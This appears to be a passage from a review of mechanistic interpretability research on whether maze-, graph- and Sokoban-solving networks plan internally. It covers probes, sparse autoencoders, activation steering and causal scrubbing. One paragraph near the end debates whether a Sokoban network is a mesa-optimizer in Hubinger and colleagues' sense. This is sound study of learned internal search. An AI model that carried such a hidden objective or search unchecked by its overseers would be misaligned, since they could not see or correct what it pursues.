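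The agreement is strong on familiar mazes because the model had learned to copy A*, and a nearly exact copy of a trace is nearly the same length. Length therefore tracks the amount of searching on those mazes, but on unfamiliar ones the copying fails and length becomes uninformative. An extreme test gave the Wilson model 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in open space with nothing between them. It solved five, and in many cases it wrote until it ran out of room. A* can find such a path with very little searching if it breaks ties well, which matters because every cell in the rectangle between the two points has the same total.

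A long trace can also be a sign that a search is going badly. When Lehnert and colleagues' Sokoban models reached a correct but unnecessarily long solution, their traces were longer than those of A* on the same puzzles. A monitor that treated length as a sign of careful work would overrate those answers. Since a swapped model's trace belongs to an imaginary maze, there is also no reason to expect its length to depend on the difficulty of the real one.

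### One search step at a time

*Planning with Transformers* avoids long traces by having the model perform only one step of a depth-first search at a time. The search here explores a finished maze instead of carving one. The model receives a text picture of the maze with the current cell, the path so far and the goal marked. For each open neighbour not already on the path, it writes a new copy of the maze with the current cell moved there. A program puts these copies on a stack, takes the top one off and gives it to the model. If there are no such neighbours, the model writes nothing, and the program takes the next copy from the stack, which returns the search to an earlier fork.

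One network learned this for mazes of 11 by 11, 21 by 21 and 31 by 31 cells. It then ran 150 searches at each size, in new acyclic mazes:

| Maze size | Average positions generated per search | Searches completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 11 by 11 | 26 | 100% |
| 21 by 21 | 107 | 100% |
| 31 by 31 | 242 | 99.3% |

Only one of the network's 450 searches failed, although together they required it to write about 56,000 copies of a maze. The network has only about 12 million parameters, but its searches were far more reliable than the traces that the 380-million-parameter models wrote.

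The paper offers a mathematical argument for short inputs. Let *ε* be the chance of an error in one step when the model sees only what it needs, *c* the highest chance of recovering from an error, and *V* the number of tokens in the vocabulary. As the number of steps grows, the chance of failure approaches or exceeds

*ε* / (*c* + *ε*)    with only the relevant text

(1 − 1/*V*) / (*c* + 1 − 1/*V*)    with irrelevant text accumulating

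With *ε* = 0.0001, *c* = 0.01 and a large vocabulary, the first bound is about 1% and the second about 99%. The second bound assumes that the model is eventually reduced to guessing as text accumulates. Lehnert and colleagues' models wrote thousands of consecutive tokens without an error on most mazes, so in practice a model can write a lot of text before that happens.

The result shows that a transformer can learn to carry out a search step very accurately, but it is weaker evidence that the transformer plans. As with beam search, the combined system does the planning. To write the next positions, the transformer only needs information about the cells around the current one. It never has to determine which branch leads to the goal, because the stack stores the alternatives and the program tries them in turn.

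The method also depends on the mazes having no loops. The text marks only the cells on the current path, so in an open map the search can reach the same cell by different routes and explore it each time. The network did not generalize to open maps, partly because of this repeated exploration and partly because it had learned only what corridors look like. Its training included mazes of all three sizes, so its high accuracy on 31 by 31 mazes does not show whether it could handle mazes larger than those it had seen.

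## Finding the maze in the model's activations

If a model outputs a path without first writing out a search, any planning must happen in its activations. Planning requires information about which cells connect, which the prompt gives as a shuffled list. The model may or may not assemble this list into something like a map. Such a map would be a world model, meaning an internal representation of the maze's structure that the model uses to produce its output.

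### Reading walls from a single token

At every position in its text, a transformer carries a list of numbers, 256 of them in jirpy. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. For one position after layer *l*,

*x*⁽*ˡ*⁾ = *x*⁽*ˡ*⁻¹⁾ + attention⁽*ˡ*⁾ + MLP⁽*ˡ*⁾

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP term comes from a small network that works on this position alone. Because layers add to the stream without overwriting it, information written by an early layer can still be present after the last layer.

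Ivanitskiy and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the path-opening marker, the last token before the model outputs the route. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream partway through the connection list cannot contain information about connections listed later. The path-opening marker comes after all of them. A token inside the path does too, but the cells already written would reveal some of the open passages.

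They then trained a linear probe for each cell, direction and layer, which makes 144 probes per layer on a 6 by 6 lattice. Each probe is a list of weights *p*, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and it predicts a wall when the weighted sum *x* · *p* exceeds 0.5.

In jirpy, the probes were most accurate at layer 2 of 12 and became less accurate in later layers. At layer 2 they could reconstruct most of an unfamiliar maze from that one token. Jirpy was trained to predict only the path tokens, not the connection list, so training did not directly reward storing the maze. Jirpy presumably learned to store it because doing so helped predict the path.

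The researchers found no clear linear map in hallway, which had trained only on forkless mazes. It may not have needed one, since following a single corridor requires only the next connection. But a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in another form. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a network trained on Sudoku, where probes for the content of single cells levelled off at 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect.

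Ivanitskiy and colleagues also probed both models at many points during training. Jirpy's map and its maze-solving improved fastest at the same times. They call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map helps. That seems right, because a single improvement in the early layers could produce both changes. Their wider sweep of models adds some support, since the very best models had readable maps, but some models solved mazes well without one that the probes could find.

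### How much of the accuracy is real

The outer walls of a maze never open, so a probe for one of them is right every time if it always predicts a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that this covers one probe in four for a cell on an edge and two in four for a corner. On a 6 by 6 lattice it comes to 24 of the 144 probes. The other 120 cover the 60 places where a passage could be, each probed from both sides. An acyclic maze opens 35 of those places, so always answering "open" is right 58% of the time. These constant answers together score

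(24 + 2 × 35) / 144 ≈ 65%

without any information from the activations. The outer walls distort a good score less than a poor one. An average of 90% would mean 88% on the inner walls, which is still far above 58%.

One remedy is to leave out the outer walls. Another is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy, as *Inside the Loop* (2026) does for transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. An outer wall has the same label in every maze, so shuffling doesn't change its labels, and the subtraction reduces its score to zero.

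Neither remedy rules out information that a probe could read from any network, trained or not. For example, averaging the prompt's tokens shows how often each cell appears in the connection list. This equals the cell's number of exits, which helps to guess where the walls are. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of a transformer that does arithmetic, reports that its probes picked up some structure that was accessible before training. Probing the same network with random weights would show how much of a map's accuracy comes from such information.

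### A head that attends to connected neighbours

Researchers can study some of hallway's mechanisms without probes by looking at how much weight each attention head gives to earlier tokens. Each layer has several of these heads working in parallel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues chose which heads to examine by measuring how far each head's output pushed the prediction towards the correct next token and away from the average of the other tokens.

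One of these heads, called an adjacency head, is in hallway's last layer and attends mostly to cells one open passage away from the current cell. It also gives some attention to cells that touch the current cell but are separated from it by a wall. In the 3 by 3 maze A from the section on altered mazes, for example, a wall separates the goal from the cell to its right, and the two are seven moves apart. This attention across walls may be one cause of hallway's wall crossings, but nobody has shown that it is.

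Hallway therefore has a head that tells connected neighbours from most of the others, but no map that the probes could read. These findings are compatible because a model can follow corridors by looking up the current cell's neighbours in the prompt at each step, without first assembling the whole maze. The researchers had not yet switched the head off to see whether hallway's paths got worse, so the head's role is still a hypothesis.

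Each cell's token enters the network as a vector called an embedding. In both models, cells that are close together on the lattice tend to have similar embeddings, although the token names don't indicate which cells are close. A cell's embedding is the same in every maze, so it can represent the grid but not the walls.

In jirpy, the researchers used a tuned lens, which converts the residual stream at any layer into an early guess at the next token. Connected neighbours became more probable relative to adjacent but unconnected cells after layer 2, where the walls were easiest to read. This correlation is expected if later layers used the map to choose legal moves, but it doesn't establish that they did.

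### A readable map that may not be used

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers can delete the direction that the probe reads. If *p̂* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *p̂*) *p̂*

and the probe can no longer read anything from it. A model that relied on this direction should now make mistakes.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) ran this kind of test on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, one of the recurrent networks that solve Maze-Hard. Linear probes could decode walls and free cells from the model's earliest states, and by the last step they could predict with about 90% accuracy whether the model's path was valid and connected the start to the goal. But deleting the probes' directions had no more effect than deleting random directions.

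The network does use its recurrent states. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced one of the two states with the corresponding state from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by between 43 and 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. So the probes had found directions that correlate with the maze, but the network evidently carried the information it needed in some more distributed form. The result for the walls also has a simpler explanation, since this network receives the original maze again at every update and could restore whatever the researchers deleted.

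### Stan, Terry and the separator tokens

Spies and colleagues looked for a map that maze transformers actually use. They studied two models from a large sweep, the best with each type of position encoding. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan, which has learned position embeddings, solved 96.6% of its mazes, and Terry, which has rotary encoding, solved 94.3%.

A semicolon follows each connection in the prompt. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the cells one and three places back, which are the two ends of the connection just listed. Each semicolon then holds a record of one connection, which later layers can retrieve.

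Stan's heads divide this work. If the lattice is coloured like a chessboard, one head attends more to cells of one colour, and the other two usually attend more to the other colour. Connected cells always have opposite colours, so together the heads attend to both ends of a connection. But after about the hundredth token, they attend five and seven places back, to the previous connection. The full 5 by 5 mazes in Stan's training data take up 96 tokens, so the unfamiliar length probably causes this change.

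To find out how the semicolons store connections, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer. A network can store more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which makes it hard to isolate any one of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each activation *x* as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its usual form,

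```
features         f = ReLU(W x + b)
reconstruction   y = D f + c
training loss    |x - y|² + λ × (sum of the features)
```

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and λ controls how strongly training discourages active features. Stan and Terry have 512 numbers at each position, which the autoencoders expand to 2,048 features. On average about 21 were active at once for Terry and 28 for Stan. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions did not change the models' paths, so the features seem to preserve what the models need.

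An autoencoder does not label its features. The researchers therefore trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from the features at a semicolon whether that semicolon followed a particular connection. In Terry, one feature was nearly always enough. In Stan, the trees needed two features, one specific to the connection and one that appeared for every connection.

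The features also matched what the attention heads write into the residual stream, especially in Stan. When the researchers replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average output over mazes without the connection, the corresponding features changed. The researchers had identified the heads and the features in separate analyses, so this agreement is good evidence that both analyses found the same thing.

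Spies and colleagues argue that autoencoders suit this work better than linear probes, because a probe tests only for properties the researcher has already thought of. That advantage was smaller here, since the decision trees used the same labels as a probe would. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites an evaluation in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing. The autoencoder was most useful for Stan, where it revealed that each connection had two parts.

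### Opening a passage inside the model

One of their interventions makes Terry behave as if there were a passage between cells (1,2) and (1,3), where the maze in the prompt has a wall. Feature 250 represents that connection. The procedure is:

1. Run the prompt through Terry's first layer.
2. Convert the residual stream at each semicolon into features.
3. At every semicolon, set feature 250 to the highest value it took in a small sample of other mazes.
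4. Convert the features back into a residual stream and run the remaining layers.
5. Let Terry write its path as usual.

Terry writes the correct path for the maze in the prompt when feature 250 is left alone. Switching the feature on makes it write the correct path for a maze in which the passage is open. The prompt is identical in both runs, so the change must come from the edited activations. The new path is also unlikely to be an accident, because most disturbances to a network would produce a broken path rather than the correct path for another maze.

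The researchers repeated this on 200 examples for each connection, counting only mazes that the model had solved before the edit. They also tried removing connections by setting features to zero. Adding connections was generally more effective than removing them, and the researchers suggest that the model relies more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't.

The difference may have another cause. Setting a feature to zero after the first layer leaves the connection's cells in the prompt, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from those tokens, much as an adjacency head might. By contrast, nothing in the prompt contradicts an added connection, because the list does not include walls. If later layers do recover removed connections, removal would fail even in a model that used both kinds of evidence equally.

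Switching on Stan's connection-specific features worked in 35% of cases. This is fairly good, because the edit supplies only one of the two features Stan uses for a connection and relies on the semicolons for the other.

Stan's removal tests were uninformative. Each began with a maze containing an extra connection, which the researchers then tried to remove. The extra connection made the prompt too long for Stan's position embeddings, so Stan failed every test before they had removed anything. The evidence that adding connections works better than removing them therefore comes only from Terry.

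Earlier attempts to steer maze models with probe directions failed. Spies and colleagues attribute this to the two-part code, since editing one direction in a model like Stan would also disturb the feature shared by all connections. The choice of token may also have mattered. If path tokens retrieve connections directly from the semicolons, editing the copy of the map at the path-opening marker would change little.

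Beckmann and colleagues made a similar edit to the taxi model trained on random walks. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. The model then chose the right move for the second intersection in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8.0% when they used random intersections. They computed these directions by averaging activations. Linear probes could read the taxi's position nearly as accurately, but directions taken from them succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases, so a probe that reads a property well can still be a poor guide to how the model uses it.

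### Maps that come from prediction alone

Models also form maps on tasks that require no route-finding. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses random 20-step walks on a square lattice, each of which must end at a given point. All such walks are equally likely, so it is possible to calculate exactly what a model needs to know to predict the next move.

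Suppose the walk has to end where it began. With *u* = *x* + *y*, *v* = *x* − *y* and *τ* steps remaining, the probability of a move that changes *u* by Δ*u* and *v* by Δ*v*, each of which is either 1 or −1, is

P(move) = ¼ (1 − *u* Δ*u* / *τ*) (1 − *v* Δ*v* / *τ*)

After six steps, a walker at (2,0) moves left with probability 33%, right with probability 18%, and up or down with probability about 24% each. These probabilities are the same for all 225 six-step walks to (2,0). A predictor therefore only needs to keep track of the position and the number of steps taken.

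Small transformers trained on these walks represent almost exactly this. After the first attention block, the average displacement so far (*x*/*t* and *y*/*t*) and the logarithm of the time account for 86% to 99% of the variation in the residual stream. The attention head gives nearly equal weight to every earlier move, and opposite moves have opposite vectors, so averaging them gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. Later parts of the network turn this average into probabilities for the next move. Jirpy may work in the same order, since its map is clearest early and fades as the prediction forms.

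The representation also contains more information than predicting the next move requires. In one version, obstacles give three positions identical probabilities for the next move but different probabilities for later moves, and the transformer still represents the three positions differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* attributes this to the architecture rather than to looking ahead, because averaging past moves yields the position whether or not the next prediction needs it. Recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted them equally well and also tracked the position, but mixed it with other information. The lattice and obstacles were the same in training and testing, so these models did not have to read a new maze from a prompt.

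In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on random walks with models trained to find shortest paths. Each prompt described a new 4 by 4 grid as a walk through randomly named nodes, with a direction between each consecutive pair. To test whether a model had built a map it could use without the directions, they erased the activations at all the direction tokens from a chosen layer onwards while the model tried to complete a loop of at least four moves. The random-walk model almost always failed when the erasure began in an early layer, but was right every time when it began at layer 8 or later. By then it had evidently transferred the grid's geometry to other tokens.

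The shortest-path models depended on the direction tokens through all twelve layers. One of them still found the shortest path every time on the kind of prompt it had trained on, but it scored only 3.6% on straight routes across a 5 by 5 grid. Finding routes successfully therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has a self-contained map. The model that never had to find routes had a clearer map than the shortest-path models did.

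### Predicting where moves lead

A map is more useful for planning if the model can predict the result of a move before making it. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (Potapov, 2026) tests this ability by giving a model a small maze, drawn in text characters, and one or more moves. The model must output the final position without seeing the intermediate ones. Moving into a wall leaves the position unchanged, and some mazes contain keys, or rivers that carry the player along. The test mazes do not appear in the training data.

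| Maze and number of moves | Ordinary transformer | With unstructured memory | With two-dimensional memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 with keys, four moves | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 4 by 4 with keys, two moves | 95.1% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 3 by 4 with rivers, two moves | 88.1% | 86.8% | 97.3% |

The third model updates a grid of activations after each move and produces its answer from the final grid, without access to the original text. The final grid must therefore contain the relevant parts of the maze. The second model has extra memory without a grid layout and did no better than the ordinary transformer, so the layout seems to matter more than the amount of memory.

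Potapov takes the ordinary transformer's errors as a sign that it learned an incomplete version of the rules. The errors may also reflect the small training sets, which had 12,000 to 20,000 examples. On 4 by 5 mazes with a single move, the same kind of model improved from 82.5% to 100% accuracy when the training set grew from 2,215 to 6,758 examples. The experiments measure only the answers, and Potapov says they do not identify a mechanism inside the ordinary transformer.

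### Why a map is not yet a plan

Potapov's dataset supplies the moves, so a model can do well without choosing any. A planner would have to make this kind of prediction for several branches and use the results to choose among them. A model must represent the maze to do that, but it must also represent the passages to follow corridors and guess at forks, or to always take the open passage nearest the goal.

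The interventions on Terry show that it uses its map, which a probe could not show. How strongly they suggest planning depends on where the new passage is. If the passage opens directly off the old path and leads towards the goal, a model could take it on reaching it, without planning ahead. The evidence is stronger if the passage lies several cells down a branch that was previously wrong, because the model then has to turn at the fork well before it reaches the passage.

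The published success rates combine all the examples for each connection, so they don't separate these cases. Sorting the same interventions by the distance between the turn and the new passage would make them a better test.

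## Looking for a plan inside the model

To show convincingly that a model plans internally, researchers would have to find future moves represented in its activations before it makes them. They would also have to find the computation that produces those moves, such as a comparison of branches or a signal that spreads from the start or back from the goal. Changing that computation should then change the route as predicted. For example, if an edit makes the model represent the left branch as blocked, the model should go right and continue legally to the goal.

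Each of these findings could be misleading on its own. If a model had memorized a route, its future moves would be readable even though it hadn't worked them out for the current maze. A model that used dead-end filling would show traces of a computation but no ordered list of moves. If an edit only makes the model walk through walls, it shows that the edited activations affect the model's moves, but it doesn't show that they contain a plan.

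Most of the detailed evidence comes from tasks that resemble mazes. The best-understood transformers find paths in abstract graphs, and the network with the clearest internal plan plays Sokoban.

### Forced moves

Reading the next few moves from a model's activations is weak evidence of planning when the path is forced. In a corridor, the connections alone determine the next cells, so a probe can predict them if the activations encode only a map. On the 6 by 6 example maze, a predictor that follows corridors and guesses at forks gets 21 of the 23 moves right on average. If the forks were scattered at random along the path, it would correctly predict the cell *k* moves ahead with probability of about (21/23)^*k*, which is 76% for three moves and 63% for five. A probe with similar accuracy may be decoding only the map.

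A better method is to record the activations before a fork and test the probe only on cells beyond it. Pairs like mazes B and C from the section on altered mazes look the same around the fork but have different answers, so using them removes many of the remaining clues. In an acyclic maze, the prompt determines the whole route, so a powerful enough probe could solve the maze by itself. Using a linear probe reduces this risk, and training the same probe on the raw input gives a baseline for how much it can do without the model.

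Teoh and colleagues used linear probes to measure how well a transformer's activations predict tokens several places ahead, and compared the results across training objectives. On maze paths, corridor cells would dominate this comparison unless forks were scored separately.

### Growing sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers on directed acyclic graphs, in which every connection is one-way and no route visits the same node twice. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names a start and a goal. The model outputs only the next node on a path to the goal.

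They measure difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps that a solver has to search before it can be sure of the move. If *P* is the path to the goal and the *S*ᵢ are the other paths from the start, then

lookahead = min( |*P*| , maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ| )

because a solver can either find the goal or rule out everything else. By this measure, a long maze can be easy. At the fork at (2,1) in the 6 by 6 maze, the goal is twenty moves away, but the wrong branch ends after three, so the lookahead is only 3.

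Random graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did badly on graphs with a lookahead of 5. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, and added extra nodes and connections to keep the model from relying on shortcuts. After training on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes each, a six-layer model was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph. Mazes with short dead ends, such as those from Kruskal's algorithm, may also be poor training for planning because they require little lookahead.

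The trained model seems to work out, for all nodes at once, which other nodes each one leads to. Every layer can merge two of these sets. If node 1 has a record of reaching node 3, and node 3 has a record of reaching node 5, the merge adds node 5 to node 1's set. Take the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8, and suppose that each node has already recorded its own outgoing connection:

| Merges | Furthest reach | Set at node 1 | Set at node 3 | Set at node 5 |
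|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 1 | 2 steps | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 2 | 4 steps | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 1–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

In the last merge, node 1 combines its own set, 1 to 5, with node 5's set, 5 to 8. Three merges cover the whole chain, whereas extending the set by one node per layer would take six. Once the sets are large enough, moving to any neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal is correct. The model is planning in the sense that it works out where branches lead, although it never has to write down a route.

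To check that the model works this way, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time to find those that affected its answer. They then replaced node names in the prompt to see which nodes each of these attention steps depended on. They counted an example as explained only if an unbroken series of merges carried information from every node on the path to the model's output. In tests on 2,000 graphs, the merging algorithm explained almost all the examples in the trained models, but the analysis did not find it in an untrained one. This is better evidence than a successful probe because the model's answer depends on these steps. Saparov and colleagues say the model may also use other methods on some graphs.

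Doubling is the most that a merge can achieve, and the trained models often fell short of it by merging smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than they needed, so training did not push them to be efficient. This may be why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) includes a theorem about what the architecture allows. For a depth-first search that checks whether the goal is within *L* steps before each move, there is a transformer with *k* layers that achieves

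*L* = 1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

or 9 steps with six layers and 33 with eight. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

Training often doesn't find a search algorithm, even when the model has enough layers to run one. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing size, with 14 runs for each size. As the graphs grew, fewer runs learned the task within 236 million examples, until almost none did. The models had enough depth, because if each layer doubles the length of path searched, eight layers cover far longer paths than these graphs contain. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models found a partial solution sooner but were not clearly faster at finding the complete one. When the models could write out a depth-first search, three layers were enough at every size tested, but larger graphs were still harder to learn.

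Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale will not produce robust search. Their evidence is limited because all the models were small and they compared model sizes on only one graph size. They acknowledge that much larger models, or training sets that gradually become harder, might succeed. Still, the difficulty appeared in graphs no larger than a small maze, such as a 6 by 6 maze with 36 cells.

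The algorithm would also need a change to work in a maze, because passages run both ways. Every cell of a connected maze is reachable from every other, so the goal eventually enters the sets of both branches at a fork. The model would have to compare distances or exclude routes that go back through the fork. Checking which set includes the goal first would not always work. If the goal is 5 moves from one neighbour and 7 from the other, it enters both sets in the same merge, when their reach grows from 4 to 8 moves.

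### Walking back from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that finds paths in trees of 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the connections from parent to child, then the goal (always a node without children), then the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

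The model chooses each move by working backwards from the goal. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child, and copies the goal to the position where the model is about to write. Each later layer looks up the node it has reached and adds that node's parent. If the path is root → a → b → goal, the second layer adds b and the third adds a, which is the correct first move. With six layers, the model can climb five levels this way before it writes anything.

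Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a network's activations with activations from another input that should mean the same thing. If the third layer only supplies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They measured the result as

recovered performance = (*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random)

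where each *L* is a loss. A value of 1 means that the replacement did no harm, and 0 means that the model did no better than uniform guessing. For paths of up to five steps, the result was close to 1. This is strong evidence that the layers do what the explanation claims, although the test preserves the model's route and does not steer it onto a new one.

On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those of commas, and later joins them to the path from the goal. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with those from another tree, the model's predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five steps but got worse for longer ones.

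The model also has a simpler rule for difficult cases, which raises the probability of children that have children of their own. This resembles the rule of never moving to a cell that appears only once in a maze's connection list. The model therefore plans when the goal is close but relies partly on this heuristic when the goal is far away, so whether it seems to plan depends on the path lengths in the test.

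The tree makes the backward walk easy because every node has only one parent and the prompt uses different tokens for parents and children. Walking back from the goal in a maze can lead to forks, so the same mechanism would need to follow several branches or remove dead ends first. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards, although the training prompts were shuffled.

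*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar limit in other small transformers trained from scratch. They solved problems requiring three steps of planning for most of the branch counts tested, but their success fell rapidly as problems became deeper or had more branches. The models that failed on deeper problems had learned a local heuristic but not the full multi-step method. Attention patterns in the successful models suggested a backtracking strategy. The limit applies to steps a model must complete before writing the next token. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can find a path in a tree if it writes out the steps from the goal to the root.

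A transformer might also find short paths without growing sets or walking backwards. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to predict shortest paths on graphs of up to 10 nodes. The models' internal representation of each graph correlated with a spectral embedding, a set of coordinates that, unlike a cell's row and column, are computed from the pattern of connections. This led them to an approximate algorithm that moves greedily towards the goal in those coordinates. If a model worked this way, it would do most of its planning when it computed the coordinates, and there might be no list of future moves for a probe to find. The correlation alone does not show that the models choose their moves this way.

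### A plan in a Sokoban network

The most complete evidence of an internal plan comes from the network that Bush and colleagues studied, which plays the grid puzzle Sokoban. Its architecture is very different from a maze transformer's. It is recurrent and convolutional, with a separate set of activations for each square of the board. It learned by reinforcement learning, and it sees the new state of the board after each move. In the 8 by 8 version they used, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

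For each square, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. When their predictions were drawn as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

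These routes developed over successive rounds of computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the network ran 15 extra rounds, and the probes predicted its later behaviour better as the rounds passed. In individual examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network replaced some direct but impossible routes with longer ones that worked. During training, the network began to solve more levels when given extra computation as the probes became more accurate.

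To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it takes the short one. They edited the activations *g* of a square by adding the probe's vector *w* for a chosen prediction:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by taking the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

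| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. A purely reactive agent might also have completed the route one move at a time, because it sees the board again after every step and the edits kept the short route blocked. But in examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan had also changed to the long route after four steps, which fits a change of plan better than a series of separate reactions.

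*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) examines how a network with the same architecture constructs its plan. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. The researchers could read the plan without probes because 59 of these, called path channels, represent future movements. A high value at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that the agent or a box will move right from there. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of this gap, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

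The network's weights extend these paths square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. This resembles dead-end filling, except that it removes only paths the network has begun to extend. When there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that cause this suppression left both routes active. The network tends to produce short routes because they connect first.

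Understanding this mechanism also let the researchers modify the network to maintain longer paths. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's next move as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using probe directions. The probes were less reliable because they had also picked up channels that merely correlated with the plan.

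Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. The network does search internally and choose among routes, but Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether these channels contain one. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, but also find that they do not record path length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The evidence for search is therefore stronger than the evidence for a separate objective guiding it.

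### Redirecting a network that solves maze images

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that does solve mazes, but from images and one move at a time. It is a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went towards the top right corner instead, much as the maze-transformer group had imagined a model might.

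The researchers collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. Its choice therefore depended partly on a distance that ignores walls.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's preferred move at the point of separation changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

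This control was only partial. The researchers measured it by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to the chosen cell:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

On 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. At 0.695, the network has only a 2.6% chance of following a ten-move path without a pause or detour, though it could still arrive less directly. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

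These experiments identify a representation of the goal, but they don't show that the network searches for a route to it. Any method that uses the goal's position would respond to the edit, whether it explores every branch, works back from the goal, or just follows corridors and prefers moves towards the goal. To show that the network searches, researchers would need to edit something it computes between locating the goal and choosing a move, such as a record that one branch is blocked. The "never" edits in Sokoban come much closer to this.

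### Models trained on mazes

Spies and colleagues intervened on maze transformers' internal maps, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues found attention heads that help with following a path. Neither study identified a computation that compares branches. The graph experiments suggest looking for two algorithms at the last token before the path. A merging algorithm would gradually link each branch to more distant cells, while a backward walk would add cells in order from the goal. Researchers could then swap the activations at that token between two mazes that differ only beyond a fork, and see whether the first turn changes accordingly.

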